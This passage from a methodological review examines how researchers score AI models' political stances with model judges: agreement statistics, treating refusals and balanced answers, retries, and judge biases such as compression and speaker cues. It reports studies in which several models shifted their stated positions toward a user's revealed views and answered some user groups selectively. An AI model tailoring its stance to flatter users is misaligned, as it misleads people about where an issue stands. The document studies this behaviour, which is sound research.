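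The human check in *Framing the Narrative* covered only answers from models with downloadable weights. The judges' pairwise correlations on those models' answers in the full dataset were 0.70 to 0.79. On answers from the three commercial models, the correlations were 0.44 to 0.62, and the judges put an answer in the same category (for, neutral or against) only 40% to 58% of the time. The human check therefore left out the answers on which the judges disagreed most, which came from the kind of systems that many people use.

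Two features of Timoneda's pilot affect the coefficient in opposite directions. The model never argued for restricting abortion, so the author used only the upper half of the scale. A narrow range lowers correlation because the same errors are larger relative to the real differences between answers. But the author had already scored the answers twice and dropped 15 whose scores differed by two or more points, and four marked as doubtful. Removing ambiguous answers makes agreement easier.

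The two judges correlated with each other at 0.923 across a broad range of topics, while their mean correlated with the author at 0.74 on 145 fairly similar answers. The gap shouldn't be read as the drop in agreement from replacing a judge with a person, because much of it comes from the sample. On those 145 answers, GPT-5.5 correlated with the author at 0.70 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.71. Together with the 0.74 for their mean, these figures imply that the two judges correlated with each other at only about 0.8 there.

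Raters can also agree on labels but disagree on scores. On a gun-control question in Timoneda's study, the judges' kappa for the labels was 0.926, the highest of any topic, but their stance scores correlated at only 0.400. They usually agreed on whether a reply took a position but often disagreed on what the position was. High agreement on the labels is therefore not evidence that the scores are reliable.

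The small samples also add uncertainty. By the standard formula, the 95% interval around 0.626 with 100 answers runs from about 0.49 to 0.73, and the interval around 0.74 with 145 answers runs from about 0.66 to 0.81. Even if the two samples had been alike, the results would not clearly show which judges matched people better.

### What counts as high enough

Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.80 as good and 0.67 as the lowest value that supports tentative conclusions. Goldfarb and colleagues applied the lower figure to their experts. Han and colleagues use labels for kappa that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, with 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". These thresholds are conventions, and nothing about stance scoring justifies a cutoff at exactly 0.80. For the invented table of 100 answers, alpha barely reaches 0.67 if all disagreements count equally,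 but exceeds 0.80 if each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size.

Choosing an agreement measure after seeing the results is risky. In Timoneda's pilot, the mean of the two judges' scores had the highest correlation and weighted kappa with the author's scores. But Claude Opus 4.8 alone came within one point of the author on 90% of the answers, compared with 78% for the mean. A researcher could recommend either the pair or the single judge by reporting only the measure that favoured it.

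Han and colleagues offer an alternative to a fixed threshold. They compare a judge's kappa with three human annotators to the annotators' kappas with each other. A judge counts as human-like if its kappa falls within one standard deviation of the human average. This standard suits the task better because it allows for material that people also find difficult, but it is rough because the standard deviation is estimated from only three pairs of annotators. Four judges scored above the human-like range, which the researchers say could mean either greater reliability or oversimplified judgments.

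How much agreement a study needs also depends on its claim. In *Framing the Narrative*, no pair of judges reached a correlation of 0.80 on the full set of answers. But when the researchers recalculated the average effect of loaded terms and built-in premises using each judge alone, all 60 estimates were in the same direction. On a five-point scale, they differed by an average of 0.09 points from the panel's estimates, which ranged from 0.25 to 2.21. The judges were reliable enough to show that the wording shifted the answers, but not how often it reversed them.

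## Scoring hedged answers, balanced answers and refusals

Raters who agree that an answer takes no side still have to decide what score to give it, if any. This choice matters little when a model nearly always takes a position. But on abortion, five of the six AI systems that Timoneda tested took no position in at least three-quarters of their answers, and their apparent politics depended on how those answers were counted in the average.

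### Seven answers near the middle

The answers in this table are invented replies to the question of whether the state should abolish the death penalty. Scores run from 0 (firmly against abolition) to 10 (firmly for it).

| Type of answer | Invented wording | Plausible score |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified support | "Abolish it, though I'd accept an exception for genocide." | 8 |
| Weak support | "It's close, but I would probably abolish it." | 6 |
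| Endorsed middle position | "I find the two cases equally strong, and I wouldn't choose between them." | 5 |
| Balanced answer | "Supporters of abolition point to wrongful executions. Opponents say some crimes deserve death." | No position |
| Disclaimer, then one-sided argument | "As an AI, I have no opinions. Executions don't deter murder, and no court can undo a mistake." | 8 |
| Outright refusal | "I can't give a view on that." | No position |
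| Side stated as plain fact | "The death penalty is a relic that modern states have no use for." | 9 or 10 |

Hedged answers include both qualified support and weak support. Qualified support limits the policy, for example with an exception for genocide, while weak support expresses uncertainty with a word like "probably". Exceptions also create a scoring problem, because "keep executions, but only for genocide" describes the same policy as "abolish executions, except for genocide". Coders would give both answers the same value if they scored the policy, but would put them on opposite sides if they scored the stated verdict, so the codebook has to specify which one to score.

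An endorsed middle position and a balanced answer can contain the same arguments in the same proportions. Timoneda separates them by ownership, meaning whether the model presents the conclusion as its own. The judges are instructed to score a reply as a position if the model says that both sides have real merit and that it wouldn't pick one, but as a refusal if the model says it can't take sides and then describes what each side says. Timoneda's refusal rates therefore include balanced answers, which most other studies count as neutral.

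Ownership is a sensible test, but its result can depend on a few words. When users who had revealed no preference asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, DeepSeek's refusal rate was 90% among the replies that both judges labelled the same way, but 18% by GPT-5.5's labels alone. Timoneda explains that the judges disagreed about whether a light-hearted non-answer expresses a view, and draws no conclusions from these replies.

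A reply that disclaims personal views and then argues for one side fits two of the descriptions in the instructions. Claiming to have no personal views counts as a refusal, but taking a stance while claiming neutrality counts as "asserts a default", the label for presenting one side as simply correct. The instructions favour the second label, which seems right because the reader gets arguments for only one side. The early models that Röttger and colleagues tested often avoided a forced choice by arguing both sides, and those replies would count as refusals under these instructions.

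Answers that state one side as fact are common on climate change, where the systems report the scientific consensus, and rare on abortion. Timoneda labels these answers separately but scores them together with positions the systems present as their own. An answer that Spain's constitution should settle the question of Catalan independence can seem merely procedural, but the scoring rules place it at 3 or 4, on the unionist side of the scale, presumably because Spanish law does not allow secession. Most of the positions Claude took on Catalonia with users who had revealed no views were of this kind, and they could be scored as neutral under another codebook.

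Giving a 5 to every answer without a clear side would treat a considered middle position, a survey of the arguments and an empty reply as the same thing. These answers can also lead to different behaviour later in a conversation, so a 5 for the first reply can be a poor guide to what follows. DeepSeek took a position on Catalan independence in only 19% of its first replies, but did so at least 95% of the time when users pressed for a direct answer. Across all three replies, its positions averaged 1.74 for strongly unionist users and 9.81 for strongly pro-independence users.

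### How the wording of a scale sorts hedges

Chalkidis lowered IssueBench's 90% threshold for "mostly" to 75% so that responses that clearly take a side would not be scored as neutral. The effect of this change depends on how the judge interprets the percentages.

Suppose ten answers each give 80% of their argument to abolition. A judge that treats 90% as the minimum for a non-neutral label marks all ten neutral, so their average is the midpoint of the five-point scale. Under the 75% wording, all ten become "mostly for", and the average moves one point toward abolition.

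The effect is much smaller if the judge picks the nearest label instead. With neutral at 50% and "mostly" at 90%, the dividing line is 70%, so the 80% answers already count as "mostly for". The new wording moves the line to 62.5%, so only answers between 62.5% and 70% change label. In IssueBench's first test, the judge labeled neutral texts as taking a side more often than it labeled texts that took a side as neutral, which suggests that it did not treat 90% as a strict minimum. The rewording is still an improvement because it leaves less to the judge's interpretation, but it can't correct a judge that tends to call clear positions neutral.

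Chalkidis describes the change as treating a symptom, since a single value still has to represent an answer's whole position. Someone who takes elements from both sides may hold a view that isn't between them. Chalkidis also found that three model judges agreed less on replies to realistic, model-written prompts (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82) than on replies to templated ones (0.91), and attributes the gap to more hedging. That is plausible, but the replies to realistic prompts were also closer to neutral, and a narrower spread of scores lowers alpha even when the judges make no more errors.

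Timoneda's abortion scale is worded differently, because its points are policies. A score of 5 means abortion should be legal with meaningful limits, presented as a compromise, and 10 means it should be legal in all cases with no restrictions. The judges had to score a hedged but clear commitment by its position, and move it toward 5 only if the hedge materially diluted it. A model that wrote "I'm not certain, but it should be legal in every case" would score close to 10. One that firmly supported a time limit with further conditions as a fair compromise would score 5.

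On such a scale, scoring a refusal as a 5 attributes to the model a specific abortion policy that it never endorsed. This is less of a problem on IssueBench's scale, where the middle label explicitly includes texts that only describe an issue.

Whether a model presents a judgment as its own can also affect its score. The scoring rules for the question of whether Nazism was evil reserve the highest values for condemnation that the system expresses as its own. Mistral's answers to users who sympathized with the Nazis scored 10 in 81% of cases. In the rest, Mistral still called Nazism evil but attributed the judgment to "historical consensus", and these answers scored lower.

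### Four rules for answers without a position

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether the state should abolish the death penalty. The model takes no position in 80 replies, 15 replies get a score of 8, and the other five get a score of 2.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score them at the midpoint | (15 × 8 + 5 × 2 + 80 × 5) / 100 | 5.3 |
| Drop them | (15 × 8 + 5 × 2) / 20 | 6.5 |
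| Report them as a separate outcome | Count them, then average the rest | 80% take no position; the others average 6.5 |
| Bound the result | Set all 80 to 0, then all 80 to 10 | 1.3 to 9.3 |

Midpoint scoring mixes how often a model answers with what it says. If *r* is the share of replies without a position and *m* is the average of the others, then

Midpoint score = 5 + (1 − *r*)(*m* − 5)

Here the score is 5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 5.3. If a new version of the model took no position in only 40 replies, with the same mix of views in the other 60, its score would rise to 5.9. A researcher who published only the score would report a shift toward abolition, although the model was just taking a position more often.

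Dropping these replies avoids that problem, but the average of 6.5 then describes only 20 of the 100 replies. A model that always answered and averaged 6.5 would get the same score. Dropping replies does little harm when refusals are rare. Chalkidis dropped 5% of the replies to templated prompts and 2% of those to model-written ones.

Studies that drop refusals often differ in which replies they drop. Chalkidis, like Bruinsma and colleagues, drops only replies that decline the request and scores balanced texts as neutral. Timoneda drops balanced texts too. The studies differ partly because their tasks do. An answer to "should abortion be legal?" can be read as the model's own view, but no one expects a blog post written on request to express that view.

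Researchers who report non-answers as a separate outcome need at least two numbers per question. Bruinsma and colleagues classify a model's text as supporting, opposing, balanced or refusing. They point out that a model may refuse to write a persuasive social-media post but write a policy memo on the same issue, so a refusal rate applies only to the tasks the researchers set.

Bounds give the range of possible averages when nothing is known about the missing positions. Their width is ten times the share of missing answers, or 8 points here. For answers that average 6.5, the lower bound stays above 5 only if fewer than about 23% of replies take no position. Assuming that every missing position would have scored between 2 and 8 narrows the bounds to 2.9 and 7.7, but the researcher then has to defend that assumption.

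A language model that refuses a question may have no settled answer, whereas a person who declines a survey question usually has a view or could form one. The bounds are therefore best read as limits on the average that would have resulted if the model had answered every time, not on a hidden belief.

### Six systems on abortion

Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. In most conversations, the user first sent seven messages that revealed a view. A strongly conservative user, for example, called abortion murder and promised to vote only for candidates who would ban it entirely. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and twice pressed for a direct answer, whatever the system had replied.

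On abortion, the users formed five groups, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and a sixth that revealed no leaning. Each system gave three replies in each of 50 conversations per group, or 900 answers. Two model judges labelled every answer and scored those that took a position, from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The analysis left out answers on which the judges' labels differed. Timoneda had registered the main design before collecting the data.

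The table shows how often each system took no position and how much its stance shifted toward the user's. The slope is the change in score for each of the four steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

| System | No position | Slope, positions only | Slope, refusals scored at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
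| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None | None |

All of these refusal rates except GPT-5.5's are far higher than the 0.8% to 20.8% that Wightman and colleagues found with European survey questions. The questions and models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from counting balanced answers as refusals.

Scoring refusals as 5, the midpoint, made several systems with clear leans look moderate. DeepSeek's positions averaged 0.09 for strongly conservative users and about 8.2 for strongly liberal ones, but it took a position in only 16% and 26% of its answers to them, respectively. Counting refusals as 5 changes these averages to roughly 4.2 and 5.8, both within the 4 to 6 range that Timoneda defined as neutral. Grok's positions leaned toward restriction for every group of users, but its overall average with refusals included was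 4.72.

Claude refused less often when the user was strongly conservative, taking a position in 35% of its answers to those users and in 5% or fewer of its answers to any other group. Scoring refusals at the midpoint almost removes this difference, because the positions Claude did take were moderate on average. Dropping the refusals leaves 65 positions given to users who had revealed a view, 48 of them to strongly conservative users, so their average mostly describes that group. The difference is visible only when refusals are reported separately for each user group.

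Timoneda classifies the systems by these patterns. GPT is an "engager", which answers most users and moves toward their views. Gemma is an "abstainer" and Claude a "selective abstainer". The other three are "conditional engagers", which seldom take a position but move toward the user's view when they do. A single average can't separate these types, because an abstainer, a system that always endorses a compromise and an engager that agrees with users on both sides could all average 5.

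Averages can hide changes over time in the same way. Timoneda had run the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the test of Grok 4.3. With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. Among answers that took a position, however, the average for strongly liberal users fell from 9.2 to between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on the turn, so Grok no longer agreed with these users. Only one judge scored both versions, so this comparison is less reliable than the main results.

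Scoring refusals at 5 can also create a pattern that is absent from the positions a model takes. On climate change, where 10 is the scientific consensus, Gemma took a position in only 52% and 58% of its answers to the two groups of sceptics, but in almost all of its answers to other users. The positions it gave sceptics were close to the consensus, averaging 9.47 for the strongest sceptics. Counting refusals as 5s lowers the sceptics' average far below that and raises the slope from 0.20 to 0.69. Gemma then appears to soften the science for sceptics, when the main difference is that it declined to answer them more often.

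Grok's slope on Catalan independence is 0.46 when only positions are scored and 0.47 when refusals are scored as 5, but the two figures measure different things. Grok answered more than half of the questions from unionists and only 5% of those from strong supporters of independence, and its positions were unionist for every group. Scoring refusals as 5 therefore gives unionists many low scores and strong supporters of independence almost all 5s, so much of the 0.47 comes from differences in how often Grok answered each group.

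### Bounds for selective answering

The slopes calculated only from responses that take a position compare groups in which the system took positions at different rates. If it takes a position more often with liberal users than with conservative users, the extra liberal conversations may be unusual in some way. The difference between the two groups' average scores would then reflect both which positions the system takes and when it takes one.

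Timoneda first applied a worst-case test, scoring every refusal at whichever end of the scale would most weaken the result. Only three results on the contested topics held up: GPT's on abortion, and GPT's and DeepSeek's on Catalan independence. A system that refuses three-quarters of the time has almost no chance of passing, even if its positions follow the user closely.

Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee published in 2009, are narrower because they add the assumption that changing a user from one identity to the other only adds answers or only removes them. If the system answers liberals more often, this means it would answer a liberal in every conversation in which it would answer a conservative. Only the extra answers to liberals can then distort the comparison.

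In an invented example with 50 conversations per group, the system takes a position with ten liberal users and six conservative users. The liberal scores are 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, and the conservative scores average 3. Four of the liberal answers are surplus, but we can't tell which four. Removing the four highest liberal scores leaves an average of 6.5, and removing the four lowest leaves 8.5. The difference between liberals and conservatives, among conversations that would get an answer either way, is therefore between 3.5 and 5.5 points.

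On abortion, the method gives a difference between answers to strongly liberal and strongly conservative users of at least 7.8 points for DeepSeek, 3.5 for GPT, 3.3 for Grok and 1.2 for Mistral. On Catalan independence, the equivalent difference is at least 8.0 points for DeepSeek and 4.1 for both GPT and Mistral. If the assumption holds, all of these systems changed their positions to suit the user. Mistral's result on abortion is the weakest, because its 95% interval starts at 0.02.

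In two cases the bounds include zero, running from −0.4 to 4.6 for Claude on abortion and from −0.9 to 1.4 for Grok on Catalan independence. Both systems answered one side so much more often that the method had to remove 86% and 91% of the larger group's answers, respectively. The evidence in these cases supports unequal answering, but it can't show whether the systems' positions also changed with the user.

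Timoneda offers the refusal rates as evidence for the assumption, but they show only the net direction. A system could refuse some liberals whom it would have answered had they been conservative, as long as the reverse happened more often. The assumption is doubtful for Grok on abortion because its refusals had no overall trend from conservative to liberal users, although it took a position with 24% of strong liberals and 14% of strong conservatives. Timoneda added the Lee bounds after registering the study, so they are a useful check but not part of the original test.

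### The case for scoring balanced answers at the midpoint

Timoneda does not treat refusals as centrism, because setting out two sides and declining to judge is different from holding a moderate view. Timoneda also gives the opposing argument that someone who reads a both-sides answer takes away the midpoint, and that the text they read is moderate whatever the model would have said under pressure.

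If the aim is to describe what people read, there is a good case for counting balanced answers as moderate. A voter who asks about the death penalty and gets two fair paragraphs has read a moderate answer, and a study that dropped it would make the model look more partisan than its readers find it. Timoneda's own hand codes for pilot answers that the judges excluded average about 5.4, which gives this view some support. The case is much weaker for outright refusals, which give the reader no arguments for either side.

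A single balanced reply may also be a poor record of the conversation, because the user may have read one-sided replies before it. DeepSeek and Mistral refused about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but they had already replied to the user's statements. In an additional analysis outside the registered plan, Timoneda had the judges score those earlier replies. DeepSeek's replies to the user's final statement averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. Gemma leaned toward strongly liberal users in three of its four earlier replies and then refused every direct question.

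The right scoring rule depends on the research question. Midpoint scoring suits a study of the average text that users read, provided that the study applies it only to balanced answers and counts outright refusals separately. Dropping answers without a position suits a study of where a model stands when it takes a side, but the study should report how many answers remain. A study of how a model behaves, including whom it answers, has to treat refusals as a separate outcome. Bounds are most useful for checking whether missing answers could explain a difference between two groups or two models.

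Reporting the categories separately is the safest default, because readers can calculate the other results from the counts. If 80 replies took no position, 15 scored 8 and 5 scored 2, readers can work out the average with the 80 scored as 5 (5.3), the average without them (6.5) and the bounds. They can't tell from a published average of 5.3 alone that 80 replies took no position.

### Asking again after a refusal

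Some researchers reduce missing answers by asking again. *Framing the Narrative* used a retry procedure, excluded the remaining non-answers from its stance scores and analysed them separately. In one part of the study, each prompt began with a short biography of an invented user. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of these prompts on the first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of them even after retries, and its non-answers were more frequent for conservative users than for liberal ones.

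Repeating an identical prompt can work because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. If a model answers a prompt with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one answer in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model answers a prompt 10% of the time, five attempts will produce at least one answer 41% of the time. The dataset then contains a stance that nine out of ten users who asked the question once would not see.

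Retries also change how much each question counts toward the average. Suppose a model answers one question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and its answers score 8 on the first and 2 on the second. If the researcher runs the test many times and asks each question once per run, the answers average 7.4. With up to five attempts per run, the average drops to about 6.3. With unlimited attempts it reaches 5, because both questions then count equally. This can be an advantage, since the average depends less on which questions the model avoids. But the completed dataset no longer shows how often the model refused on the first attempt, so researchers need to record that rate separately.

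Pressing a model for an answer is a stronger intervention because it changes the prompt. Timoneda's users pressed twice in every conversation. On Catalan independence, Mistral took a position in 1% of its first replies, 13% after the first press and 61% after the second. Grok's rate rose from 9% to 32% and then 50%.

Later answers may also differ from early ones. With strongly unionist users, Grok took a position in five first replies, which averaged 2.80, and in 45 replies after the second press, which averaged 1.23. The pressure may have made Grok more unionist, or Grok may have first held back in the conversations where it would have been more unionist anyway. Five early answers are too few to tell which explanation is right. Scores from pressed answers are therefore comparable only with scores from the same turn, and they raise the same doubt as forced choice, since few users may ever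 push a system that far.

*Framing the Narrative* checked whether missing answers had distorted its results by comparing liberal and conservative users only where a model had answered across the ideologies, and the effect of the user's politics remained. The check is sound for the models that stayed in the analysis, but the researchers had excluded Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from this part because too many ratings were missing. Its refusals depended on the user's politics, so the comparison omits a model whose results could have depended heavily on how refusals were treated.

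## Judge bias toward particular positions

Careful rules for refusals and balanced answers don't help if the model judge misreads the answers that do take a side. Judges can introduce a political bias in at least four ways:

- a constant shift, which moves every score the same distance toward one side
- compression, which pulls every score toward neutral
- reliance on speaker cues, which makes the score depend on who appears to have written the text
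- leniency toward the judge's own family, meaning models from the same developer

Suppose two models are asked whether the state should abolish the death penalty. Careful human coders would score their answers 8 and 3, on a scale from 0 (firmly against abolition) to 10 (firmly for it). Each row of the table shows the scores a judge with one fault would give those answers.

| Fault | First answer | Second answer | Gap |
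|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Constant shift of one point toward abolition | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Compression of 40% toward the midpoint | 6.8 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Speaker cue that adds one point to the first answer | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Own-family leniency that moves the first answer 40% toward the midpoint | 6.8 | 3 | 3.8 |

A constant shift in the judge's scores preserves the gap between the two models but makes both scores wrong. Compression keeps both models on the correct side and in the correct order, but it understates the gap between them by 40%. It would also understate the effect of a new prompt or model version by 40%.

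A judge that is lenient toward its own model family can reverse a finding. The first answer is actually 3 points from the midpoint and the second is 2, but the lenient judge places the first at 1.8 points and the second at 2. A cue about who is speaking can distort a comparison in the same way when it differs between the models being compared, for instance because each answer names its author.

### Where judges place the middle

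Khetan and Khetan (2026) tested whether judges score a balanced answer as neutral in *PoliticsBench*. Their benchmark puts eight models through role-play scenarios on subjects such as trade unions and surveillance. Judges rate each response from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five counted as left and five as right. A formula turns the ratings into a lean score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

Three judges, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also scored three control answers. On average, they gave the left-leaning answer +50.1, the right-leaning answer −62.3 and the deliberately balanced answer +15.5. Khetan and Khetan conclude that current judges do not treat political neutrality as the exact centre.

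The other two controls don't fit a constant shift of 15.5 points very well. Subtracting 15.5 from their scores gives 34.6 and −77.8, so the right-leaning answer would have to be more than twice as far from the centre as the left-leaning one. If the two answers were instead equally partisan, the centre would lie halfway between their original scores, at −6.1, which is slightly to the right. Researchers could correct for a constant shift by subtracting 15.5 from every score, which would lower Claude's average in the benchmark from 24.8 to 9.3 and Grok's from −7.8 to −23.3.

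The scoring formula offers another explanation. Two of the ten traits describe how an answer argues more than what it supports. "Nuanced pragmatism", which includes balancing competing values, counts as left, and "moral certainty" counts as right. The formula subtracts 10 from each rating, multiplies the result by a weight (+0.875 and −1 for these two traits) and adds everything up. Suppose a judge gives a balanced answer 18 for nuanced pragmatism, 4 for moral certainty and 10 for each of the other eight traits. The total is

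(18 − 10) × 0.875 + (4 − 10) × (−1) = 7 + 6 = 13

A judge that read the answer perfectly could therefore still place it 13 points to the left. The three judges' scores for the balanced control had a standard deviation of only 1.59, although Khetan and Khetan had chosen the judges for their different leans. A shared formula explains that agreement at least as well as a shared political bias does. The +15.5 is good evidence that the scale's neutral point is misplaced, but weak evidence that the judges misread the text.

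Other evidence for a leftward shift is older and less direct. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Hernandes and Corsi in which GPT-4 showed a slight left-leaning skew compared with humans when classifying the political bias of news sources. An outlet's reputation can affect how the model classifies it, so the result may not apply to unsigned answers.

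*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a nearly constant shift, though one unrelated to left and right. The study asked seven models to analyse invented legal cases in which one country wrongs another, then swapped the two countries. A judge compared each pair of answers and scored how unequally they treated the countries, from 0 to 15. On pairs of countries in conflict or tension, GLM-4.7 gave the models scores 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

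The two judges still ranked the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93. Their agreement on individual pairs, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC, where 1 is perfect), was 0.89 ignoring any constant difference between the judges' scores and 0.74 counting it. The choice of judge therefore matters much more for a model's absolute score, such as 3 out of 15, than for whether the model is rated less even-handed than another.

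### Compression toward neutral

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found what looks like strong compression in Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, which each have about 7 billion parameters. The models labelled 280 tweets about abortion as against, in favour or neither. In the human labels, 67.5% were against abortion, 16.4% were in favour and 16.1% were neither. Mistral and Qwen each labelled only 43.9% as against, and Zephyr only 27.9%. Kotte calls this neutrality bias.

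Compression and a shift toward the other side both reduce the share of "against" labels, so that share alone can't distinguish them. Kotte reports that the labels moved toward "neither", which points to compression. But even a judge that treats both sides alike would distort the results for a collection this lopsided. If it missed half the stances on each side, "against" would drop from 67.5% to about 34%, and "in favour" from 16.4% to about 8%. Opponents' lead over supporters would shrink from 51 percentage points to about 26.

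Changing the instructions did not reliably help. Letting the models reason before they answered raised Mistral's figure to 53.9%, the best result for any model, but lowered Qwen's to 40.7%. An instruction about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's to 37.1% and raised Qwen's slightly, to 46.1%.

Kotte confines the finding to this set of tweets. The study is a preprint about small models and covers only one stance topic. The tweets come from the collection that Mohammad and colleagues built, in which coders could infer a stance that the writer never stated. A small model that misses an allusion to abortion will answer "neither" because it has not understood the tweet, not because it avoids strong labels. Model answers usually state their topic, so this problem should be smaller when judges score them.

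Not all larger judges have this fault. Llama 3.1 70B tended to err in the opposite direction in IssueBench's first check, so researchers can't correct for compression by a standard amount and have to measure it for their own judge.

### Measuring shift and compression

Mirrored answers allow a researcher to measure both. These are two texts with the same structure, length and hedging that argue for opposite sides. Let the true scores be *T* and 10 − *T*, let *b* be the judge's shift, and let *k* be the share of each answer's distance from the midpoint that the judge preserves. The judge then returns

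*J*₁ = 5 + *k*(*T* − 5) + *b*

*J*₂ = 5 − *k*(*T* − 5) + *b*

Solving for the two faults gives

Shift: *b* = (*J*₁ + *J*₂) / 2 − 5

Compression: *k* = (*J*₁ − *J*₂) / [2(*T* − 5)]

Suppose the true scores are 8 and 2, and the judge returns 7.3 and 3.7. The shift is (7.3 + 3.7) / 2 − 5 = 0.5, and *k* is (7.3 − 3.7) / (8 − 2) = 0.6, so the judge moves every score 40% toward the midpoint and then adds half a point. This is the same algebra used for a proposition and its negation, applied here to the judge instead of the tested model.

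The shift calculation only requires the two answers to be equally far from the midpoint. Measuring compression also requires the true scores, so people have to score the answers first. Good mirrored answers are hard to write. Arguments about wrongful executions, for example, have no exact counterpart on the other side. Readers from both camps should check the pairs, and the researcher should average over many of them so one lopsided pair doesn't decide the result.

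The control answers should include balanced and mildly hedged texts, because clear cases are too easy to reveal much about judge bias. In PoliticsBench, for example, the judges separated the left-leaning and right-leaning controls by more than 112 points. A balanced control also tests the codebook, and would have exposed the problem with "nuanced pragmatism" before any model was scored.

A study with human labels can also report errors separately for each side, because totals can hide large errors. Kotte gives an example from hate speech labelling. Zephyr estimated that 43.0% of tweets were hateful, exactly the human figure, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. The two kinds of error cancelled out in the total.

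Researchers can detect a judge's bias on abolition by comparing how often it labels an answer neutral when human coders say the answer supports abolition with how often it does so when they say the answer opposes it. A judge that labels 20% of supporting answers and 10% of opposing answers neutral compresses one side more than the other, which shifts the average against abolition. Across many issues, researchers need to group answers by political side, because grouping them only by "for" and "against" would put support for a tax and support for a border wall on the same side.

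This test needs more human labels than many studies collect. With 50 answers on one side, an error rate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%, a study needs about 200 answers on each side.

### Speaker cues

In an earlier experiment, party labels changed how human coders scored Austrian statements about immigration. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated that experiment with four models that are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model coded all 200 statements without a party label and then under each of four party labels. They ran everything ten times and used the most common code.

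The Green label raised the probability of a positive code by 13.9 percentage points. The radical-right Freedom Party's label lowered it by 15.9 points and raised the probability of a negative code by 17.2 points. The centre-left Social Democrats' label, which had no detectable effect on the human coders, raised the probability of a positive code by 6.7 points.

The evidence for the centre-right People's Party is weaker. In the simpler analysis, its coefficient was −0.09 and indistinguishable from zero. It was −0.40 and statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between statements. The human experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, so the claim that centrist labels sway models but not people is reasonably secure only for the Social Democrats.

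Vallejo Vera and Driggers also conclude that the labels affected models more than people. In the analysis that matches the human one, the Green label raised the models' probability of a positive code by 45.6 points, compared with 22 for people. But this kind of regression measures a label's effect relative to the unexplained variation. Models that code a statement almost the same way every time leave little unexplained variation, so their estimate can be larger even if the labels changed no more codes than they did for people. The 13.9 points from the simpler analysis give a better idea of how many codes changed overall.

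The party label also affected how closely the models agreed with the human coders. GPT-4o's agreement with the coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68 on statements with the Social Democrats' label and 0.37 on those with the Freedom Party's. Validating a judge on one party's statements could therefore be misleading about its accuracy on another's.

Evidence from newer models comes from tasks other than stance coding. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models, including DeepSeek Reasoner, rate how far they agreed with short texts. Attributing the texts to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell the most overall, by 6.18% compared with no attribution, and it fell by about 24% on politics and international relations. These results don't show errors in stance coding, because a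 judge could agree less with a text and still label its stance correctly.

The masking test in Poli-Bias is closer to what a judge does. Abboud and colleagues hid the country names in a subset of the prompts and answers and had the judges score them again. Claude Opus 4.5's masked and unmasked scores had an ICC of 0.97. When Claude rescored the unmasked answers, the ICC was 0.99, so hiding the names changed the scores only slightly more than rescoring alone did. The ranking of the models stayed the same.

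Masking lowered scores by 0.20 points more for countries in conflict or tension than for fictional countries. The study's main finding is that models treat countries in conflict or tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. The gap ranges from 0.50 points for the most even-handed model to 2.11 for the least. The 0.20-point effect is small compared with 2.11 but not with 0.50, though it is an average and may differ between models.

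Two human annotators who couldn't see the judges' scores rated 50 pairs of answers, half chosen at random and half because they were especially likely to produce disagreement. On the random half, the annotators' weighted kappa was 0.81 with each other and 0.69 with Claude. Country names hardly changed Claude's scores, so its lower agreement with the annotators suggests that the names were not the judge's main problem.

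Other researchers who run the same test need to rescore some unmasked answers too, because otherwise they can't distinguish the effect of the names from ordinary variation in the scores. Masking works less well when the answer describes a recognizable event or quotes a party slogan. It should leave the proposition intact, because a judge can't score an answer about aid to Ukraine without knowing which country would receive the aid.

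### Leniency toward the judge's own family

Concern that judges are lenient toward models from their own family comes mostly from research on quality ratings. Chalkidis cites work by Panickssery and colleagues in which models favoured their own outputs. Neither end of a stance scale is better, so it is less obvious what favouritism would look like there. Most plausibly, the judge would score its own family's phrasing as more neutral than it is, perhaps because the judge and the model it is scoring learned similar ideas of what a neutral answer sounds like.

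The simplest precaution is to choose judges from developers whose models are not being tested. Chalkidis used no judge from the developers of the tested models, and Abboud and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic, which makes their main judge. By contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4.1 were both judges and tested models in PoliticsBench, and GPT-4.1 mini judged a newer model from its own developer.

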